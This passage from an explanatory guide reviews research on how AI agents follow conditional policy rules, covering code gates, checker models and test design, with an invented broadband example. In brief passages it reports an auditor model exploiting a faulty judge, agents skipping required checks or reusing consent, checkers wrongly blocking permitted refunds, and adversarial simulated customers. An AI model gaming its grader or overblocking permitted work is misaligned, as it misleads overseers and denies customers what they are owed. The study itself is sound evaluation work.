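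The question about past actions matters because a condition often stays true after the model has acted on it. Once a guest has mentioned a two-year-old, the cot rule's condition holds for the rest of the conversation, but one offer is enough. A ban on other offers, by contrast, must stay in force. The form therefore includes a question about whether an action is one-off or continuous, and the model should repeat a one-off action only if the condition stops being true and then becomes true again. The Alder's distress rule combines a one-off offer with a continuous ban. Parlant's instructions treat such a mixed rule as continuous, so the assistant might offer the duty manager in every reply. Splitting the rule in two would avoid this.

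Karov and colleagues ran 87 scenarios five times each. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Reasoning before the answer | Choosing which rules apply | Full reply, including tools | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Free reasoning | 80.9 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| The form | 84.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |

The form beat free reasoning by about 18 of 435 runs, and the comparison favoured it. The prompt's worked examples included completed forms, but the free-reasoning examples gave only the final answer, with no reasoning to imitate. The researchers also wrote both the form and the scenarios. The form took 29% less text than free reasoning for choosing rules, but about three times as much for choosing tools.

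These are early results on a model that is now old. The earlier experiment with JEV and GPT-6.1 suggests that restating helps mainly when a model identifies the facts correctly but fails to apply them. Most of JEV's errors were of this kind, and giving it its own answers about the facts helped. Doing the same barely helped GPT-6.1, which had mostly got the facts wrong.

### Training the rules into the model

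Policy documents can reach about 50,000 tokens, which the model must process in every conversation. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to internalize a policy so that a short label could replace it in the prompt.

They first tested what makes a policy hard to follow, using artificial policies that varied in the number and detail of the tasks, the depth of nested if-else rules, the size of the database, and the difficulty of the request. Database size made little difference, and they didn't control the difficulty of requests. The table shows the percentage success rates with the policy still in the prompt.

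| Model | 3 tasks, no nesting | 12 tasks, no nesting | 3 tasks, three levels deep | 12 tasks, three levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 71 | 68 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 47 | 64 | 0 |

This experiment comes closer than the handbook tests to separating the effect of the number of rules from the effect of their interaction. Each task has three details to get right in the policies with three tasks, and 12 in the policies with 12 tasks. If errors are independent, Claude's 84% and 47% both correspond to about 94% accuracy per detail, so compounding alone explains the drop. Nesting lowers the accuracy per detail, to about 86% with three tasks. Liu and colleagues also conclude that nested conditions are the main difficulty.

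A language model sorts the policy's rules into factual, behavioural, simple conditional and complex conditional, then writes training material for each type. It writes paraphrases and questions for factual rules, and adds demonstrations for behavioural rules. For conditional rules, it invents many cases in which a customer's details determine the outcome, such as how many bags a silver member can check in free. The researchers then add worked examples of complete tasks.

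The 2025 version of the paper reports results for five tasks with rules nested three levels deep. Qwen2.5-32B scored 1% with the policy in its prompt and 85% after training on 30,000 worked examples. The same training lowered the stronger Qwen3-32B from 53% to 47%, though it also allowed a much shorter prompt. With only 1,000 examples, Qwen3-32B reached 16%.

On τ-bench, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.96% to 28.70%. Those percentages match 31 and 33 successes on the 115 shop tasks, so the gain may be only two tasks in a single run. The agents also received each request all at once, so they didn't have to draw out facts in conversation.

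The main drawback is that the trained model does poorly when the rules change. After the researchers replaced the policy with a new one, the trained Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 5 to 8% of cases, compared with 53% for the untrained model with a policy in its prompt. A hotel that revised its Saver rule every spring could find its assistant still applying last year's rule. More worked examples also made the model better at the tasks but lowered its score on questions about the policy from 59 to 13 out of 100, which is the reverse of the pattern in the fact-probe experiments.

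Training can also reward compliance directly. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent whose reward for each answer was scaled by how well the answer followed a rulebook. Even a true statement could lower that score, such as telling an invited friend how large the referrer's bonus would be. With this reward, the agent made things up less often, but its answers matched the expected intent less often.

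### Blocking forbidden writes in code

Rewording, reasoning and training all leave the final decision to the agent. Operators can instead use a gate, which is code that inspects each call to a write tool and rejects the call if the database shows that a rule forbids it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on the corrected τ²-bench airline tasks, where the cancellation tool accepts forbidden cancellations. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the final record was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

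Four gates blocked ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to any record the agent hadn't opened. They raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five tries rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

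Gates are particularly effective against false claims. In one task, the customer lies about when they made the booking. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The cancellation gate doesn't use the customer's statements as input, so the lie can't affect its result.

But some gates were much more accurate than others. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five raised success by three points. A model that misreads a baggage rule may get it right on the next try, but a faulty gate will wrongly refuse every customer in the same situation until someone fixes the code.

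Correctly blocking a call doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. In all five attempts at one task, the gate kept rejecting a forbidden call and the agent never found a permitted alternative. When a gate does help, part of the benefit may come from the rejection message, which identifies the rule the agent broke. The researchers tested neither a block without an explanation nor a prompt that simply stressed the same rules.

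### One cancellation rule, two kinds of fact

The airline's cancellation rule shows how far code can go. The agent may cancel if

$$\text{not flown} \wedge \big(\text{under 24 hours} \vee \text{airline cancelled} \vee \text{business} \vee (\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered reason})\big).$$

From the airline's records, code can determine the booking time and everything else except the covered reason.

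| Booking, with no part flown | What code can conclude | What a model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Made 21 hours ago | Cancellation allowed | Nothing |
| Older, economy, uninsured, flight running | Cancellation forbidden | Nothing |
| The same, but insured | Depends on the reason | Whether health or weather is the reason |

"I'm ill" is clearly a health reason. "I haven't been able to face flying since Dad's funeral" may or may not be one, and no field in the reservation will settle it. A gate that reads only the database can confirm the insurance, but it has to leave the agent to judge the reason or get an answer from something that reads the conversation.

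Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026) translated the airline and shop policies into Datalog, a language for logical rules about stored facts. Their system takes the cabin and booking time from the records and the customer's reason from the conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (*POLICYGUARD*, 2026) report that an earlier version of this airline policy identified the reason by searching for listed keywords, which can fail when a customer uses other words. Datalog treats any fact it can't establish as false (the closed-world assumption), so if the program doesn't recognize that a customer is ill, it finds no valid reason and refuses the cancellation. Datalog rules can call a classifier instead of using keywords, but then a model is making the judgement again.

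The consent rule has a similar weakness. It accepts a confirmation from any of the customer's earlier messages, even one about a different reservation, so an agent could use a customer's approval of one cancellation to justify another, much as Claude Opus 5 reused a patient's consent for the wrong clinic.

Despite these flaws, enforcement raised average success at the airline from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%. Success at the shop, where the tools already enforce some rules, rose by only about a point. The checks typically took less than a millisecond, so most of the work is in writing and verifying the rules.

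A policy translated into code can also be stricter than the original. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes guardrails verified with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In its τ²-bench runs, the system stopped 164 calls solely because its rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy. Formal verification can guarantee that a program enforces the coded rule, but someone still has to check that the coded rule matches the company's policy.

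### A second model that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results, so PolicyGuard uses a second model to check each proposed write. This model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, and marks each requirement as met or unmet. It then either allows the call or returns feedback on what is missing, such as a reminder to ask whether the customer wants insurance.

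The table shows the percentage of the 50 airline tasks that the GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four tries, with this safeguard and with others. In the self-check, the agent reviews its proposed call against the same policy and checklist. ToolGuard is a set of automatically generated code checks. PolicyGuide, a later system by the same researchers, turns the policy into a flowchart.

| Safeguard | All tasks | Agent should refuse | Agent should make a change |
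|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 75.0 | 19.2 |
| Flowchart in the agent's own prompt | 48.0 | 83.3 | 15.4 |
| Self-check | 50.0 | 83.3 | 19.2 |
| ToolGuard | 52.0 | 87.5 | 19.2 |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0 | 100 | 19.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 91.7 | 34.6 |

PolicyGuard made the agent perfectly reliable at refusing forbidden requests but no more reliable at making permitted changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 100% on refusals, and Sonnet improved slightly on permitted changes. ToolGuard cut Sonnet's reliable success on permitted changes from 50% to 19%. A safeguard that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a stronger one that needs it less.

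Kang and colleagues also tested a checker that had the policy but no checklist and couldn't see the conversation. The agent then completed none of the permitted changes in 104 attempts, because the checker couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed to anything. On forbidden requests, this checker did slightly better than one that could read the conversation (99.0% success against 95.8%), so a test containing only forbidden requests would have favoured it despite its failure on permitted changes.

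When the checker had the conversation and the policy but no checklist, first-try success on permitted changes fell from 43% to 26%, so reading the conversation wasn't enough by itself. Adding the checklist restored success to 44%. When the checker had the checklist and a strict instruction to block if any item was unmet, but not the policy, success was only 29%, partly because it had less information about which items didn't apply.

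PolicyGuard also makes conversations longer. On tasks that required a change, it added nearly four turns to GPT 5.4's average of 19, while ToolGuard added nearly six. Using a smaller checking model cut the cost per attempt by about 13% but lowered the overall score from 58% to 52%.

Two cases from *TACT-Bench* (2026) show how a checking model and code can each fail. In the first, an online marketplace had approved a customer's refund, and the customer's profile contained the entry that the policy uses to record a completed review. A checking model correctly noted the entry but blocked the refund three times on the grounds that the review was incomplete, and the agent then passed the customer to a person. In the second, code allowed an agent to send a password-reset link to an address on file, although the customer had lost access to that inbox. That information appeared only in the conversation.

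### Catching what the agent never proposes

A check on write tools can stop a false trigger but can't detect a missed one. If the Alder's assistant sends condolences without connecting the guest's message to the Saver rule, it won't propose a refund for the check to inspect.

PolicyGuide checks more often, each time the customer writes. Kang and colleagues had a language model turn each policy into a flowchart in advance. At each check, a second model finds the first unfinished step for each open request and sends the agent its next instruction. Code stores the position in the flowchart, so neither model has to keep track of it.

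This was the only safeguard in the table that made GPT 5.4 more reliable at permitted airline changes. With it, the model completed nine of the 26 tasks in all four attempts, up from five. At the phone company, where policies often prescribe a sequence of tests and repairs, the score on all tasks rose from 19% to 61%. At the shop, the score rose by only two points, which could be chance. The checking model costs about $0.40 per conversation.

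On a subset of shop tasks, putting the flowchart in the agent's prompt and leaving the agent to follow it alone lowered reliable success on permitted changes from 56% to 31%. Much of PolicyGuide's benefit therefore seems to come from having a second model track progress and remind the agent at each step. The flowchart still matters, because the same checker scored 52% on the airline tasks with the plain policy and 62% with the flowchart.

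PolicyGuide also introduces errors. In an audit of 18 failures, Kang and colleagues attributed ten to the checking model transferring the customer to a person too early. PolicyGuide is also less strict than a gate, because after stopping one unauthorized write, it lets further writes through until the customer next replies. This prevents the endless loop of rejections that Reddy and colleagues saw, but it also means that a forbidden call will go through if the agent immediately repeats it.

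In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code checks facts in the records, and a decision model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The system, JevAct, treats a requirement as unmet only if the decision model puts the chance that it is met at 5% or less. This should limit wrongful blocks, but it also lets through violations when the model is less certain.

JevAct also deals with unresolved conditions. Suppose the phone company's policy is to turn on roaming if the customer is travelling. A language model that turned this into a checklist could count the step as settled "if the user is not traveling", even though nobody had asked about travel. The researchers told the model that a condition nobody has discussed hasn't been ruled out. The checklist then includes asking about travel as a separate step, and JevAct sends the agent back if it tries to give up before asking.

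All eight agents they tested at the phone company improved. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, completed in all three tries rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. At the airline, four agents improved on this measure and two got worse. The researchers had to switch off the check on giving up for the airline, because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. An agent should usually keep trying when a phone has no signal, but asking more questions won't help an airline customer who isn't entitled to a cancellation become entitled to one.

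The Alder could use a gate to check the booking facts behind its Saver rule, but its distress rule governs what the reply says, which must include an offer and not mention dinner. PolicyGuard wouldn't catch a violation of the distress rule, because it doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. A second model could review each reply before the guest sees it, but it would have to infer whether the guest was distressed. If it made as many mistakes as the model in the earlier example, about a third of its alarms would be false.

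## How to test conditional rules before and after deployment

Published tests can show an operator which remedies tend to work, but they don't contain the operator's own rules. Take Tern, an invented British broadband company, whose sales assistant has these lines in its system prompt:

> Our switcher discount, 20% off the first year, is for new customers coming from another provider. Run a line check before applying it.

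The line check is a tool that shows which company supplies broadband at an address.

### Writing down what the rule means

Tern should first list every rule in the prompt as a condition and an action, including rules without an "if". The switcher rule becomes "If a customer is new to Tern and is leaving another provider, offer 20% off; otherwise, don't." This doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention the discount first or wait for the customer to ask. Customers who have never heard of the discount can't ask for it, so Tern wants the assistant to mention it first and needs to add that instruction to the prompt.

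The list also shows where rules overlap. If another line gives students a lower price "with no further reductions", a student who is leaving another provider meets both conditions, and Tern has to choose which rule to apply.

The next job is to write down when the condition holds, when it fails and when it is unresolved.

| The customer | Condition | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pays another company for broadband and will cancel | Holds | Offer the discount |
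| Has Tern broadband and wants a faster plan | Fails | Quote the normal price |
| Is leaving a parent's home and has never had a contract | Fails | Quote the normal price |
| Has broadband but hasn't named the provider | Unresolved | Ask, or run the line check |
| Left another provider three weeks ago | Tern must decide | |
| Uses broadband that is in a partner's name | Tern must decide | |

If two of Tern's salespeople would treat the last two customers differently, Tern should rewrite the rule before testing it. Otherwise the test would measure how often the model guesses what the answer key's writer had in mind. If Tern decides that a contract counts when it ended within the past 30 days, it needs test customers whose contracts ended 29, 30 and 31 days ago.

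### Building the cases

A minimal pair can start from an ordinary message:

> I'm with Fennel Broadband until the end of the month. What would your 500-megabit plan cost me?

The condition fails if "Fennel Broadband" becomes "Tern", and is unresolved if the customer says only "my contract runs until the end of the month". In a control version, the customer asks about the 900-megabit plan, which should change the price but not the decision about the discount.

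Tern should give credit only when the assistant handles the whole group correctly. An assistant that ignores the message and offers the discount at random, with probability $q$, gets both halves of a pair right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 25%. If the group also includes the unresolved version, an assistant that chooses at random among offering, quoting and asking gets all three right at most one time in 27.

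Tern should then keep the facts the same and vary how the customer reveals them:

- The customer writes "I'm switching to you from Fennel".
- The customer complains about Fennel's engineers, then asks for a price ten messages later.
- The customer writes "I've got to send BT their hub back", so the model has to know that BT sells broadband.
- The customer mentions no provider, but gives an address where the line check shows Fennel.

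If the assistant offers the discount to the first customer but not the third, it can apply the rule but has trouble recognizing the condition.

The way customers talk can greatly affect how well an agent performs. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite a simulated customer's manner to find one that made a particular agent fail, while keeping the customer's goal and facts the same. On τ³-bench, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 81.5% to 56.2% on the phone company tasks, from 86.7% to 76.7% on the airline tasks and from 78.4% to 71.6% on the shop tasks. In the failed conversations, customers often gave little information or added their requests one at a time. When information was sparse, the agents often trusted what the customer told them without checking it.

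The drop depended on which model played the customer. When two other models used the manner found for the phone company, the drop was between 4 and 5 points instead of 25. Tern should therefore test with more than one model as the simulated customer before concluding that its assistant handles terse customers well.

Fact probes can then narrow down the cause of each failure. Tern could ask the model whether BT sells broadband, whether this customer is leaving another provider, and who is entitled to the discount. It should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question might otherwise remind the model of the rule. If the model doesn't recognize a small provider's name, adding a list of providers to the prompt should help.

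### Generating cases from a policy

Writing cases by hand is manageable for one rule, but 100 rules form 4,950 pairs that might interact. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates combinations automatically. A language model extracts the rules from a prompt, rates their difficulty, and scores each pair from 1 to 10 by how likely they are to come up in the same conversation. A program starts from a random rule and adds others, favouring likely pairs, until the total difficulty passes a target. The language model then writes a customer request and database records to match the chosen rules. For Tern, this might produce a request from a student who is leaving Fennel and wants to keep a phone number.

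Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 cases each for τ-bench's airline and shop settings, which had 50 and 115 handwritten tasks. Across six models, scores on the generated and handwritten tasks correlated at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop. This suggests that generated cases can rank models, though six models of very different strength would probably rank in the same order on most reasonable tests. But GPT-4o passed 70% of the generated airline cases and only 44% of the handwritten ones, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how often it would fail real customers.

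A generated case may also have the wrong answer. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such mistakes by having a language model interpret the same part of a manual twice. The first is a list of checks for one scenario, such as "the agent must run a line check" and "the agent must not apply the discount". The second is a formal model of which tool calls the manual allows in which situations. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, then looks for disagreements between the two interpretations.

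Write $C$ for the checks and $W$ for the formal model. The solver first searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that satisfies

$$C \wedge \neg W,$$

meaning that it passes every check but breaks the formal model. Suppose the checks for an existing Tern customer require a line check but forget to forbid the discount. The solver would find a sequence in which the assistant runs the check, sees "Tern", and applies the discount anyway. It also searches for sequences that the formal model allows but exactly one check rejects, since that check may be too strict. A language model proposes repairs, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

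Of 703 generated cases, 285 reached the final test. Most of the others still had conflicts after the automatic repairs, and Anand and colleagues left those unreviewed. For the cases that pass, the solver shows only that the two interpretations agree. GPT 5.4 wrote both, so they could share a misreading, but Anand and colleagues inspected every accepted case and found none.

### Checking how the agent reached its answer

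Suppose a customer truthfully says they are with Fennel, and the assistant applies the discount without a line check. The outcome is correct, but an existing Tern customer who made the same claim would also get the discount. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss. It describes a clinic whose prices depend on membership. When a patient gave a customer number and added "I am a Gold member", nearly every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership.

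A run counts as a near miss if the agent never retrieved a fact the policy depends on but the final record is still correct. To find these runs, the researchers write code that enforces the policy for each write tool and replay it for every change the agent made. Wherever the code needs a fact, a program searches the earlier tool results for it, including results from other tools that would have supplied it.

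This method produced the 8% to 17% that Im cites for the airline. Six models each attempted the 50 corrected tasks four times, and the percentages are out of the runs in which a model called a write tool. Those runs include failures, so the share among successful runs must be higher for at least some models. Qwen2.5-72b, for example, called a write tool in 144 runs but succeeded in only about 78 runs overall.

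Kang and colleagues counted individual changes in successful runs instead. Without a safeguard, 25.4% of the changes at the airline and 47.6% at the shop lacked a required look-up. With PolicyGuard, the share rose to 32.5% at the airline and barely changed at the shop (47.3%). With PolicyGuide, it fell to 15.6% at the airline and 34.7% at the shop.

The search program needs testing too. When GPT-5.1 Codex wrote the program, only 35% to 41% of the near misses the program reported were real. The version Claude Sonnet 4 wrote exactly matched one researcher's labels on about 400 runs.

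Anand and colleagues' results also suggest that skipped look-ups are common. The six models they tested failed 10,895 checks. In 76% of these, a required call was missing. In another 20% the model made a forbidden call, and in only 2% it made calls in the wrong order. The calls missing most often were look-ups, such as retrieving an item's details or checking whether it was in stock. The 76% partly reflects how the test counts failures, because a call with the wrong details counts as missing, and an agent that gives up early misses every required call after that point.

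One of the shop cases shows why the look-ups matter. A customer wants to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6-36B made six look-ups and correctly changed nothing in all five attempts. Two smaller models opened the order and immediately tried to change it in all five of their attempts.

Tern can't assume that an assistant will act on the result of the line check just because it runs the check, since Panavas and colleagues found agents that ran a required check and then acted against it. Tern can test both steps with a minimal pair in which two customers send the same message claiming to be with Fennel, but the line check shows Fennel for one and Tern for the other. The assistant passes only if it runs the check for both customers and applies the discount only for the one whose line is with Fennel.

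### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose the assistant handles 20 independent cases without an error. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14,$$

so at 95% confidence Tern can rule out only error rates above about 14%. With $n$ error-free cases, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate that Tern can't rule out |
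|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error in the 300 would raise the limit, and Tern would then need about 473 cases with no more than one error to bring it back to 1%. Tern also has to count missed and false triggers separately. If it tests 150 switchers and 150 other customers and finds no errors, the limit on each error rate is 2%, not 1%.

These limits are valid only if the test cases are independent and resemble messages from Tern's real customers. Three hundred rewordings of the Fennel message, or 300 runs of it, are closer to one independent case than to 300.

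Repeated runs are still useful because they measure consistency. If an assistant succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds on four in a row with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Tern should keep the results for each case as well as the average, to find the messages that fail every time.

### Reporting missed and false triggers

Suppose Tern's test has 250 cases and gives these invented results.

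| Condition | Offered the discount | Quoted the normal price | Asked or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds (100 cases) | 82 | 12 | 6 |
| Fails (100 cases) | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Unresolved (50 cases) | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The assistant's overall accuracy of 76.8% hides large differences between types of cases. It failed to apply the rule in 12% of the cases where the condition held, and wrongly applied it in 3% of the cases where the condition failed. It did worst when the condition was unresolved, asking or checking only 30% of the time and usually behaving as if the customer weren't switching.

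Condition-behaviour triggering accuracy, the measure from *Learning When Skills Work* mentioned earlier, also combines missed and false triggers in one figure. It averaged 91.47% across five benchmarks and four models. A language model inferred the conditions from earlier runs, and the method kept only those the agent could observe before deciding. An operator's conditions may therefore be harder to recognize.

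The meaning of the 91.47% score depends on how often the conditions held. In a separate experiment on three of the benchmarks, they held in 152 of 494 situations. With that mix, an agent could score 91.47% by missing about 28% of triggers and making no false ones, or by missing none and triggering falsely in about 12% of the situations where the condition didn't hold.

The same experiment measured what happens when an agent ignores the conditions. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, performing a behaviour when its condition held changed 14.0% of outcomes from failure to success and 7.0% from success to failure. When the condition did not hold, performing the behaviour changed 9.5% from failure to success and 29.5% from success to failure. For Tern, a false trigger costs 20% of a year's income from a customer who might have paid full price, while a missed trigger may cost the whole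 sale, so Tern needs the rates of both errors to decide what to fix.

### Letting a model look for failures

Handwritten test cases cover only the situations their writers thought of. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, the auditor, to play a customer and find ways to make an agent break its rules. Within a conversation, the auditor earns full credit the first time the agent breaks a particular rule, half credit the second time, and none after that. It loses credit for messages that a real customer would be unlikely to write.

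The agent was a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules. Some were conditional sales rules, such as mentioning premium options when they are available. Across 50 conversations, the best trained auditors got the agent to break 11 rules. A larger untrained model got it to break seven, and a fixed script got it to break one.

Two alternatives to a trained auditor exposed at least as many rules, which weakens the case for training one. A script written with expert knowledge of what triggers each rule also exposed 11 rules, and a model playing an ordinary cooperative customer exposed 12 because it completed bookings. Tern's staff know what triggers the switcher rule, so they could probably do as well with cases written from their own list. A trained auditor might still help with a long policy, since it found more violations than the expert script while covering the same number of rules.

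A rule may also have no violations because the test never created a chance to break it. One auditor kept asking about a group of eight, which was over the passenger limit, but the agent never tried to book, so the limit was never tested. More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches. For each rule, Tern should report how many conversations got far enough for the assistant to break it.

### Errors in the grading

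An answer key can be wrong, as it was for about half of the original τ-bench airline tasks, or too narrow. Anand and colleagues removed checks that would have failed an agent for writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" in an address. Another check accepted only cookies for a patient who needed sugar, although the manual listed several suitable foods. Tern would make the same mistake if its checker searched for "20% off" and failed an assistant that wrote "£24 a month instead of £30".

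A published MANTRA case, based on a video game's guide to playing a doctor, shows how hard it is to spot mistakes in a test's checks. The user asks for eye drops for a patient. Inspecting the patient reveals a faint glow, which the guide lists as a sign of radiation poisoning, so the agent should inspect the patient before giving the drops. This is a good test of an inferred condition. But the checks require bed rest, while the guide entry printed with them prescribes anti-radiation medication. Another part of the guide may explain the difference, but if not, an agent would fail the test for following the guide.

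Model judges also make mistakes. Mishra and colleagues used one to check four rules during training, then had two of the researchers label 208 of its cases. The researchers agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the judge agreed with them only 39.6% of the time. Its flags were correct 65% of the time for failures to mention premium options, 12% for failures to suggest a round trip, and 0% for missing confirmations. One auditor learned to exploit these errors. During its training, the number of missing confirmations that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302, but a check in code confirmed none of them.

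A judge can also share the agent's misreading. Levi and Kadar used GPT-4o to write the cases, play the customer and judge the results, and also tested it as one of the agents. Suppose a model interprets "coming to us from another provider" to include someone whose contract ended two years ago. It could write that case, offer the discount and approve the offer without anyone seeing an error. Using a different model as the judge helps, but only people at Tern can decide what the rule means. They should label a sample of the judge's verdicts, including passes, where a shared misreading will usually appear.

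Simulated customers sometimes don't follow their script. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a test that gives simulated customers different personal traits, and found that the customer made an error that affected the task in 244 of them (28%). For example, a customer who is supposed to be leaving Fennel might tell Tern's assistant that they have no broadband. The assistant would then correctly quote the normal price and fail the test.

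Xie and colleagues excluded such conversations from their results. When people reviewed 150 failures that the automatic filter had accepted, they judged 148 to be valid and found an identifiable agent error in 143. An operator who uses such a filter should also apply it to successes, because removing only invalid failures would inflate the score.

### Sampling live conversations

Suppose Tern's assistant has 10,000 conversations a month after launch. Most are with existing customers and people who are only browsing, and 500 are with people leaving another provider. The assistant misses 10% of those 500 and wrongly gives the discount to 1% of everyone else.

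| | Got the discount | Didn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving another provider | 450 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 9,405 |

False triggers are easy to find because each discount leaves a record. Someone who reads 50 of the 545 conversations with a discount will find about nine false triggers. The 50 missed triggers are spread over 9,455 conversations, or about one in 189, so someone who reads 50 of those conversations will most likely find none.

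Tern can improve its odds of finding missed triggers by searching for the names of other providers and phrases such as "my contract ends". Suppose this search picks out 600 conversations without a discount, and 40 of the missed triggers are among them. Reading 150 of these conversations should turn up about ten missed triggers. The search would leave out another ten, which are in the remaining 8,855 conversations, probably because those customers revealed the fact indirectly. A language model might not find them either, since it could overlook the same hints as the assistant.

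Tern therefore also needs a random sample of the conversations that the search didn't pick out. If it reads 300 and finds no missed trigger, the true rate could still be about 1%. That would be 88 missed triggers, more than twice as many as in the 600 conversations that the search picked out.

Some missed triggers leave no evidence in the conversation, because the customer never mentions a provider and the assistant never asks. Tern could run line checks afterwards for a sample of customers who gave an address, or survey new customers about which company they used before. The survey would still miss the people Tern most needs to know about, those who saw the full price and went elsewhere.
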